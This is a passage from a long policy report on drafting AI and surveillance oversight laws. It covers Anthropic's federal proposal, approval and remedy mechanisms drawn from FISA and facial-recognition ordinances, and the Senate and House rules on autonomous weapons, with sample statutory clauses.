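The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption language "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a different outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. The details, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), differ from the leaked draft on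 nearly every disputed point.

| Point | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Who decides to block | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition | The government, through a "well-defined administrative process" |
| What it can block | A model that meets the casualty or damage threshold | Releases, and also internal training and use, that pose an unacceptable risk |
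| State laws on frontier models | Displaced | Mostly kept, with federal law as a minimum |
| Cover from lawsuits | State courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Existing liability stays, and compliance is no shield |

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He said the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and does not suit the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Sacks had questioned why the labs needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

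A threshold can largely answer the objection about fixed costs. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier developers. But a threshold also exempts smaller models that people can download and modify, which safety advocates consider risky. Amodei's answer to the September question is that a single company's defection could endanger the public. That is a good reason for a mandate, but not for Anthropic to write it.

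Anthropic does have a commercial interest here. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is ahead in the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. It already has outside evaluators at work, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none. A limit on the whole industry's pace could also protect whoever leads when it starts. But the waiting period could hurt the leader, because it would keep a much stronger model from helping to build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the leader most. Whether Sacks is right depends on the details, and Amodei has published only an outline.

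The plan would give powers to two groups besides the companies. The first is the federal executive. The European Commission can restrict a model's availability on the EU market, but Amodei would let the US government stop a company from training one. An administration with that power could grant approval in exchange for concessions, such as fewer limits on how agencies use a model. This is plausible because the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over contract terms in February. Amodei wants the defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but a process helps only if it limits the grounds for refusal as well as setting the steps.

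The evaluators would also gain power. They would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls, and testers would check models for skills in hacking and biology. A tester who proves that a model can break into a network may learn a working method of doing so. Amodei would let government agencies do the testing, and nothing in the outline excludes intelligence agencies.

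Some of this access already exists without a statute. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A law could make companies keep such promises, and it would be the right place to limit what evaluators do with the access.

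### Clauses that contain the by-products

CALEA required remote delivery of intercepted calls and allowed monitoring on a company's premises only in emergencies. An AI bill can instead have evaluators work on site, with no permanent connection leading out of the building. Because a company could tamper with tests run on its own machines, the bill should let evaluators bring their own tests and keep the results. It should also require a log: "The company shall record every use of access under this section in a log that neither it nor the evaluator can alter, and the inspector shall review the log each month." Logs can shorten the time an intruder goes unnoticed, though they would not have kept Salt Typhoon out.

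The ban on other uses has to cover results as well as access. A drafter can write, "No person may use access, tools or findings obtained under this section for an intelligence, military or police operation." Evaluators will sometimes discover a serious flaw in other people's software, so the bill should require them to report it to whoever can fix it. Otherwise, an agency might keep the flaw for its own use. The bill also needs a rule against bargaining, such as "An agency may not attach a condition to a decision under this Act unless the condition reduces the risk it has identified."

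For lawsuits, the bill can adopt the ordinary negligence rule: "Compliance with this Act is evidence of reasonable care and is not a defence. A decision not to block a model does not approve it." Companies will object that they have less reason to be frank with evaluators if a plaintiff can later use the findings. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who report their own unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents are excluded. An AI bill could waive the fine for a late or incomplete safety assessment that a company reports itself, and still let anyone the model injures sue.

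The effect of a bill that preempts state law depends on whether a federal duty replaces each state duty it removes. A committee can list the state provisions that would disappear and write the federal equivalent beside each one. Where there is none, the bill deregulates the activity that the state provision covered. The bill can prevent this with a clause such as: "This Act displaces a state requirement only where a federal requirement on the same subject is in force and is at least as strict."

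## Decide who approves a use and what follows a breach

An access log or a rule against misusing findings protects people only if someone can refuse a request and the agency faces consequences for a breach. Most oversight bills therefore require approval before a use, and some add a remedy for breaches. But once a judge, a council or a trained operator has approved a use, critics find it harder to argue that it was unlawful or reckless, so an approver who agrees to everything protects the agency from criticism without limiting what it does. A drafter should check how often each kind of approver has refused or changed a request, and whether anyone argues against the request.

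### Approval inside the agency

The least demanding rule lets a senior official of the requesting agency approve the request. The FBI does this with national security letters, which require banks, telephone companies and internet providers to hand over customer records without a judge's order. It made 29,203 such requests in 2025, according to figures the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress. That year the government made only three applications to the FISA court for business records.

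The gap is partly legal, because the letters cover only certain kinds of record and the court's power over business records shrank when part of the Patriot Act expired in 2020. Agents do not seem to have simply switched from court orders to letters. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* lists 212 business-record applications and 15,229 letter requests about Americans for 2012. By 2025 the letter requests about Americans had also halved, to 7,519.

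The FBI reports the requests it made through national security letters but not those its officials turned down, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found significant violations of law in the FBI's use of the letters, and found that the bureau had under-reported their number. Internal approval can restrain staff when outsiders check it, as the fall in the FBI's searches of section 702 data suggests. A bill that relies on internal approval should require the agency to log the requests its officials refuse and let an outside auditor read the log.

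### A judge who hears one side

A judge considering a wiretap application hears only from the government, since telling the target would defeat the purpose. EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders* lists 73,006 ordinary wiretap orders and 44 refusals from 1968 to 2018, or one refusal in about 1,660 applications. Of the 44 refusals, 21 came by 1980, when judges had granted only about 8,000 orders. Since then they have refused about one application in 2,800. Prosecutors may have learned what judges expect, or judges may have grown used to the applications, and the figures fit either explanation.

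The FISA court's record seemed even more one-sided until officials changed how they counted.

| Court and period | What officials counted | Applications | Refused, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wiretaps, 1968–2018 | Formal requests | 73,050 | 44 (0.06%) |
| FISA court, 1979–2014 | Mostly final applications | 36,712 | 12 (0.03%) |
| FISA court, 2016–2023 | Proposed applications | 6,463 | 319 (4.9%) |
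| FISA court, 2025 | Proposed applications | 257 | 18 (7.0%) |

The government must normally send the FISA court a near-final draft of its application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. According to a letter that Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a staff lawyer checks the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of any weaknesses. The judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government. The government can then add facts, ask for less, request a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop it. Until 2015 the published figures covered only applications that had made it through this process.

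The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the courts to publish their own figures, including modified and denied applications, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The 2025 results differ greatly depending on whether final or proposed applications are counted. The Justice Department counted final applications and reported that the court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, changing eight of them. The courts counted proposed applications and reported that judges granted 157 of 257 as submitted, changed 82, refused 15 in part and refused three entirely.

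A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge approves everything. It is also weak evidence of careful review, because an agency may revise an application only in small ways. Walton reported that 24.4 percent of matters in three months of 2013 had involved substantive changes, but he conceded that which changes counted as substantive could be a judgment call. A bill can require better evidence with this line: "The court shall publish each year the number of draft applications it received and the number the agency narrowed or withdrew after the court's questions."

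Revising a draft does not help if its facts are wrong, since nobody involved has a reason to dispute them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The inspector general then sampled other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 whose files could be checked, though the department later judged very few to be material. Berman's *Reimagining Surveillance Law* concludes that such violations are the norm in foreign intelligence surveillance, even though most are inadvertent. It also criticizes the FISA court for letting problematic practices continue while the government works out a remedy.

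### How "relevant" came to cover every call

A court that hears only one side can also stretch the meaning of a statute. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court for "any tangible things" needed in a terrorism or spying investigation. In March 2006 Congress tightened the section by requiring facts that gave reasonable grounds to believe the items were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The court issued its first order for bulk telephone records on 24 May 2006, according to an index of FISA documents from the Federation of American Scientists. Within three months, the relevance requirement that Congress had added as a limit had become the legal basis for collecting records of nearly all the calls of several companies' customers.

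The government argued that the whole set of records was relevant to terrorism investigations because nobody knew in advance which records showed terrorists' calls, and analysts could find those calls only by searching all of them. Government lawyers also pointed out that courts had long read "relevant" generously when prosecutors demanded documents for a grand jury. The court's orders did restrict searches: analysts could look up a number only if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to a terrorist group.

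No opposing party was present to reply that a grand jury's demand concerns a particular investigation and a limited period. The telephone companies could have challenged the orders, but none did before the programme leaked in 2013. In August 2013, seven years after the first order, the court wrote its first opinion explaining why every record was relevant.

The judges did intervene in other ways. In March 2009, after learning that the National Security Agency had checked incoming records against thousands of numbers that nobody had properly approved, Walton ordered the agency to seek the court's permission for each search. He wrote that the privacy rules had been broken so often that a critical part of them had "never functioned effectively". Several months later the court let the agency approve its own searches again. From 2010 to 2013 judges modified 560 of the 691 business-record applications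 in EPIC's table, about 81 percent. Most of the applications had nothing to do with bulk collection, and the judges kept renewing the bulk orders during those years. A court can therefore modify most applications and still leave a legal interpretation untested.

The appeals court that ruled against the programme in May 2015, in a suit by the ACLU, had heard both sides. It called such a broad idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". It also rejected the argument that Congress had accepted the reading by renewing the section, because most legislators and the public could not have known about it. Hearing both sides does not guarantee this result, since the trial judge had also heard the ACLU's arguments and sided with the government.

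The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law weeks later, required each application to contain a "specific selection term". It also directed the FISA court to appoint an outside adviser in cases that raise new legal questions, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. But its definition of that term includes an address and "any other specific identifier". Two of the three business-record applications in 2025 did not identify an individual, an account or a personal device, according to the Justice Department's letter.

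A drafter can define the limiting word in the bill, for example, "A record is relevant only if it concerns a person, account or device that the application names." The bill should also appoint someone to argue against any new interpretation and require the court to publish a summary of each one it accepts. Agencies will object that publication reveals their methods, but a summary can omit those and still show legislators what a word in their statute now means.

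### A person who checks the machine

AI bills often require a person to review a system's output before anyone acts on it, which makes that person the final approver. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking they require. He also argued that the policies legitimize faulty tools, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the reviewer, and the reviewer can blame the software.

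The accuracy of a face search depends heavily on who checks the results. In a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, participants examined lists of candidates that passport software had proposed and made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist examiners with long training did 20 percentage points better. Any of these reviewers would satisfy a bill that requires only "human review."

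Newer experiments partly support Green. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed discriminatory advice as often as advice from a system designed to be fair. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. As software improves, a human check may therefore catch fewer errors and could even introduce new ones.

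In three Dutch experiments reported in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. Civil servants tested after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks did not show this pattern, which the researchers attributed to greater awareness. If they are right, oversight can improve when the people doing it have seen the harm a bad system does.

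A bill should still require people to review the software's matches, but it should also make the agency prove that those reviewers catch errors. Airport scanners already test screeners by occasionally showing them an image of a threat that is not there and recording whether they notice it. An equivalent clause would be: "The inspector shall plant false matches among those that operators review, and publish the share they reject." An agency whose operators accept most of the planted matches could no longer present their approval as a safeguard.

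### Approval by an elected council

Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify it, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. For local government, he suggests copying ordinances like the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. Departments there must publish a report on a surveillance technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it in an open meeting before voting.

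By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had surveillance oversight laws, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in seven of the 14 places that had passed one by then. Four were inactive, two had laws too new to judge, and she could not verify the status of the last. The inactive places were generally smaller, and their police may have had nothing new to submit.

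Councils rarely refuse requests to use surveillance technology. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet written to support a similar law in Portland, Oregon, covers seven Californian jurisdictions. It lists one permanent rejection since 2016 and no order to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara County had submitted policies for more than 130 types of technology and the others about ten each, so the rejection rate was roughly one in 190. The police chief of Davis said the "council has approved most of what we've asked for".

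This figure is as ambiguous as the courts' figures, because staff usually amended a policy after hearing from residents and experts. It also leaves out the facial recognition bans that San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley passed before any department had asked for the technology. It is out of date too, because San Diego, which later adopted a similar ordinance, has withdrawn its approval of licence-plate readers.

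Oakland's ordinance goes further than most by adding a privacy commission of residents. Before approving a technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the technology's benefits outweigh its costs. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a proposal to expand the city's licence-plate cameras, and a council committee then tied 2–2, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reports that the full council approved the two-year, $2.2 million contract by 7–1 after four hours of discussion. The ordinance forced a public argument, but the council could still reject the commission's advice. A lawsuit has accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission requested.

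Gaps in such ordinances are easy to miss. Cities Today reported that San Diego's council exempted police from some disclosure duties so that they could keep working with federal task forces, and allowed unapproved technology in emergencies. Fidler found that only three of the 14 places banned non-disclosure agreements with vendors. These agreements can keep a council from learning what it is voting on. A drafter can close that gap with one sentence: "The council may not approve a technology whose supplier forbids disclosure of its functions or error rates."

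### Approval by a regulator

An independent regulator can build up expertise that councillors and duty judges lack, but whether that expertise matters depends on the regulator's formal powers. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority issued a negative opinion on the interior ministry's live facial recognition system because no law permitted it. Parliament then suspended facial recognition in public places, except for police uses that the authority approved, which gave the authority a veto over police use.

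The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has no veto. In January 2014 it concluded by 3–2 that section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection of telephone records, and it found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The collection continued for almost two more years. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's four members, which left it without a quorum. A bill that relies on a regulator should therefore let it refuse a use, give its members fixed terms, and state that the permission lapses while the regulator cannot act, which would give a government a reason to fill vacancies.

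### Evidence that a court excludes

Approvers will sometimes fail, and an agency may skip them altogether. The traditional American remedy is suppression, in which a court excludes unlawfully obtained evidence from a trial. The wiretap law of 1968 includes such a rule, which gives police a reason to follow the procedure because they can lose a conviction over a careless order.

Courts have narrowly interpreted the federal wiretap law's rule excluding unlawfully intercepted evidence. In *Dahda v. United States* (2018), a federal judge in Kansas had signed wiretap orders whose wording allowed interception beyond the judge's district. A lower court refused to exclude the evidence, and EPIC urged the Supreme Court to reverse, arguing that judges should not invent exceptions to the statute. The Supreme Court let the evidence in without dissent, reasoning that the orders were valid without the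 excess wording and that the prosecution had not used evidence from a listening post outside Kansas. The rule also covers only telephone calls and spoken conversations. When Congress extended the law to electronic messages in 1986, it left them out of the rule, so a defendant whose emails police intercepted unlawfully must rely on the Constitution to have them excluded.

Suppressing evidence does not help people who are never prosecuted, and defendants can seek it only if they know how the police found them. *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance* describes "parallel construction", in which investigators hide the source of a lead from the courts. Police could do this with a face search by treating the match as a tip and building the case on a witness who later picks out the same person. An AI bill should therefore require prosecutors to disclose any search that contributed to an investigation,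 even if they do not plan to use the result at trial.

### Lawsuits and the problem of proof

A right to sue also depends on people being able to find out that they were affected. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702. They regularly spoke with people abroad who were likely targets, and some had begun to travel overseas to avoid using the telephone. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue because they could not show that interception of their own calls was "certainly impending". It held that money spent on avoiding surveillance did not count as an injury, since people could otherwise create a right to sue by acting on their fears.

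In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court majority thought that section 702 surveillance would still face review, because prosecutors would have to notify defendants when they used evidence from it. At the time, prosecutors were not notifying defendants whose cases had been built on such surveillance. The Justice Department changed its practice and gave the first notice that October.

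A leak was the main reason the ACLU's suit over section 215 succeeded where Amnesty's had failed. Snowden had revealed an order covering customers of Verizon, the ACLU's telephone company, so the ACLU could prove that the government had collected its records. Without that proof, it would probably have lost on the same ground as Amnesty.

Illinois removed much of this obstacle for biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to tell people and get their written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Anyone "aggrieved" by a breach may claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that a plaintiff does not have to prove any harm beyond the breach. The case concerned an amusement park that had scanned a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass.

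Companies then paid settlements, including $650 million from Facebook over its photo-tagging feature and $100 million from Google. In 2022 Clearview AI agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States, and to sell nothing to Illinois police for five years. The ban on police sales added a limit that the Act lacks, because the Act exempts state and local agencies and their contractors. Private suits can therefore change what companies do, but a drafter who wants to use the Illinois law as a model for controlling police would need to remove the exemption.

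In 2023 the Illinois court ruled that a company broke the law each time it scanned the same person. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had scanned the fingerprints of up to 9,500 employees, estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature responded to the size of the awards by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. A claim against White Castle over collection alone would then be worth at most $47.5 million, even if every breach was reckless. The duty to get consent did not change, and awards of that size are still large enough to attract lawyers. A remedy that can bankrupt an employer is likely to lose political support, so a drafter should cap it from the start.

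Texas's 2009 biometric law lets only the attorney general sue, and none did until 2022. The state then won $1.4 billion from Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2024. Public enforcement can produce bigger payments than private suits, but officials can also leave a law unenforced for years.

American city ordinances fall between these models. Eight of the 14 that Fidler studied gave residents some limited right to sue, often after a fight in the council, and the California fact sheet counted three legal actions by 2022. Supporters take this small number as a sign that the laws are workable, but it may also mean that few residents learned of a breach.

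### Deletion and prosecution

Requiring deletion takes away what an agency or company gained from a breach. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete both images and the face recognition models it developed from them. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after false matches led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting. It also ordered the company to delete the images it had collected for the system and any algorithms built from them.

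Regulators can order police to delete data too. Sweden's privacy authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 after officers used Clearview AI without authorization, and told them to get the data they had sent to the company erased as far as possible. Such an order is weak because it is unclear how much can be erased once data has left the agency. In 2018, the NSA avoided that problem by deleting lawful records along with unlawful ones. Telephone companies had sent it call records it had no right to receive, and because it could not separate them from the rest, it decided to delete every record it had collected under the 2015 Act.

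Criminal penalties are weaker than they look, because a policy that superiors endorsed is harder to punish than one employee's misconduct. Unlawful wiretapping carries up to five years in prison under American federal law, and FISA has a separate offence for officials, yet nobody faced charges over President Bush's secret interception programme. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and it had advised that the programme was lawful. It did win a conviction against an FBI lawyer who had altered an email used in the Carter Page case, but he received probation.

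The table gives sample lines for a bill on police facial recognition.

| Remedy | Sample line | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "The agency shall tell each person it identified within 90 days, unless a judge allows a longer delay." | The agency |
| Exclusion | "No court may admit evidence obtained in breach of this Act, or evidence derived from it." | A defendant |
| Private suit | "A person whom an agency searched for in breach of this Act may recover $1,000 without proving further harm, once for each investigation." | Anyone affected |
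| Deletion | "The agency shall delete data obtained in breach and any model trained on it, and the inspector shall confirm the deletion." | The inspector |
| Prosecution | "The inspector may refer a suspected offence to a prosecutor who does not advise the agency." | A prosecutor |

If opponents will accept only one of these, notice is probably the best one to keep. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false face match, learned about the software because an officer mentioned it during questioning. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search. Police will say that notice can warn a suspect's associates, so the clause lets a judge delay it.

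## Test vague standards and waivers in military AI bills

A court or an inspector can enforce a rule only if they can tell when an agency has broken it. The leading American proposals on military AI would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it is hard to tell when a commander has fallen short of that standard. The phrase comes from the Pentagon's own policy, and Pentagon officials have interpreted it since 2012. A drafter who copies an agency's policy into law should check which decisions the statute would take away from the agency.

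### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, sets the policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

The directive calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to a Congressional Research Service analyst cited by Basumallik and colleagues. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any radar of a listed type. The commander has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, and so has complied even if the drone then picks a radar and destroys it without anyone's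 approval. In 2018 the US government told a United Nations working group that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that no single level of judgment suited every situation.

The main procedural check is a review by senior officials, all from the Pentagon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before troops use it. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised guns that defend crewed ships against incoming missiles.

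The directive also lets any of the reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review for a weapon if there is an "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the separate legal review.

Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. Since the fiscal 2024 defence act, the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if a waiver runs longer than expected, and that the annual reports might omit waivers from earlier years. A waiver announced for six months could therefore last for years without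 a second notice.

### How "any lawful use" raises the stakes

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He argued in his memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including designating the company a supply-chain risk. On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to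 be public.

Under a contract for any lawful use, the company gives up its own limits and relies on the law's. A directive is a weak limit here because it is policy, and officials can argue that a use that departs from policy is still lawful. A statute is stronger, and it can help either party. If it bans a use, the company has grounds to refuse. If it permits a use with conditions, the company must allow that use once the department meets them. If the statute includes a waiver, the company must also allow uses that would otherwise break the conditions.

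OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how much a contract's limits depend on the rules they refer to. The terms OpenAI published in 2026 bar the department from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive requires human judgment but not human approval of each strike, so that clause may exclude very little. Similarly, American agencies can lawfully gather a lot of data about people without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law still allows much of the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to refuse.

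### The Senate and House drafts

The annual National Defense Authorization Act is a natural place for these rules, because Congress nearly always passes it. Congress has even used it to extend section 702. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. The Republican majority accepted text on autonomous weapons that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House committee had approved a shorter version days earlier.

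| Point | Rules in force | Senate committee draft | House committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | No specific ban on autonomous weapons | AI or autonomy in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Left to an updated directive |
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment, as policy | The same phrase in statute, plus "ultimate human responsibility" and a list of technical conditions | Policy must preserve "existing human command responsibility" and identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force |
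| Review | Senior officials, twice | Writes the existing review into law and adds testing criteria | Left to an updated directive |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | Does not address it | Left to an updated directive |
| Reports | Notice of waivers, annual reports, briefings on changes | Adds a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Less detail, more deference to the Pentagon |
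| Time to update the directive | 90 days, under the June memorandum | The statute itself sets the main rules | One year from enactment |

Individual senators proposed other limits. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, which the Senate draft does not address. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require human authorization before an autonomous weapon kills, and ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for launching nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The wider coverage matters because semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets chosen by an operator, do not need the senior review. Liang notes that the committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the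 other Democratic proposals.

The committee did take substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, say Kelly's provision would ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. But the text only requires the military to design and use its systems in a way that "enables" commanders to exercise responsibility, and a commander can have that ability without approving any particular strike.

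### Try the standard on hard cases

A vague standard is easier to judge if the drafter writes down some disputed cases and checks whether the text would forbid any of them. The three cases below are hypothetical.

As a first test, suppose an enemy jams a drone's radio link and the drone keeps attacking vehicles of a listed type. Under the directive, the commander can argue that the required human judgment took place at launch. The Senate draft is stricter because it requires a system to allow supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack. Read strictly, this means the drone must stop when it loses contact, but under a looser reading, a timer that makes it land after an hour would be enough. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon would have a strong incentive to adopt the looser reading.

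In the second case, software proposes targets and an officer approves each one after 20 seconds. This exceeds the directive, which does not require a person to approve every strike. The Senate draft's conditions, as Liang lists them, set no minimum time or amount of information for a decision, and the experiments on human oversight give little reason to trust approvals like these. Another section of the draft, based on a bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would at least make the Pentagon assess whether AI erodes soldiers' skills.

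In the last test case, an AI system ranks nuclear targets, and the president chooses one and orders the launch. The Senate ban applies only to the decision to launch, so it allows the ranking. Gillibrand's bill would forbid the ranking.

Before voting, a committee can send such cases to the agency and ask for written answers. If the agency replies that the text forbids none of them, the standard adds little to the policy it copies. The answers would also help a court later, as the Senate's debate did in *Keith*. The Senate committee considered its defence bill in closed session, so there is little public record of what its members thought "appropriate" meant.

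Some of the Senate draft's conditions pass this kind of test. An inspector can check whether a weapon keeps records of its target selection, whether an operator receives adequate monitoring data and whether a manual override works. The House draft also has a condition that an inspector can check, which is whether a named commander was responsible for starting and ending an attack. A final act could combine the conditions from both drafts.

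Two other parts of the Senate text weaken its conditions. It requires systems to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy", so the department can change part of its statutory duty by rewriting the policy. A drafter can avoid this by naming the version in force on a fixed date. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to confirm that weapons work against realistic opponents, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The testing requirement will do little if the office lacks testers, so a bill should fund the testing or make approval depend on the office's signed finding.

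### Does codification restrain or endorse?

Supporters of codification can point to the June memorandum. If a president can order a rewrite of the directive in 90 days, its protections last only as long as the administration wants them. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to put robust safeguards in the 2027 act. The defence committees must already be briefed on a rewrite, but they can learn of it up to 30 days later and have no power to stop it. With a statute, weakening the standard would require a vote. A vendor with a lawful-use contract could also cite the statute, which is firmer than policy.

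The case against codification is that Congress would endorse a practice it has never openly debated. The Senate draft would not authorize autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because no law forbids them now. Besides setting conditions, however, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) would establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, and section 1641 concerns the use of AI agents "at scale and speed". These provisions could lead the military to use autonomous weapons more often and allow it to field more of them, even though the range of lawful uses would narrow slightly.

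Government lawyers can also argue that Congress endorsed a practice, as they did in *Keith* and in the litigation over telephone records. Courts rejected the argument both times, but only after the practices had continued for years. Courts might never correct a practice involving autonomous weapons, because people attacked abroad have almost no chance of bringing a case in an American court.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September without waiting for a statute (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo then set deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress passes section 917 now, it will give statutory backing to a plan already under way and get the safeguards as a concession.

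Codifying the directive is worth doing if the statute includes the conditions that an inspector can check. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would achieve little alone, and the call to maximize use does not belong in a safeguard. It is hard to know whether the Republican majority would have accepted the conditions without that call. If it would not, legislators should treat the package as a trade and ask what wider use they are accepting in exchange for the conditions.

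Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. If a statute refers to the definition in the Pentagon's directive, officials could remove a weapon from the statute's coverage by changing that definition, much as Congress narrowed the FISA exclusivity clause in 2007. The act should therefore contain its own definition.

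### No final text yet

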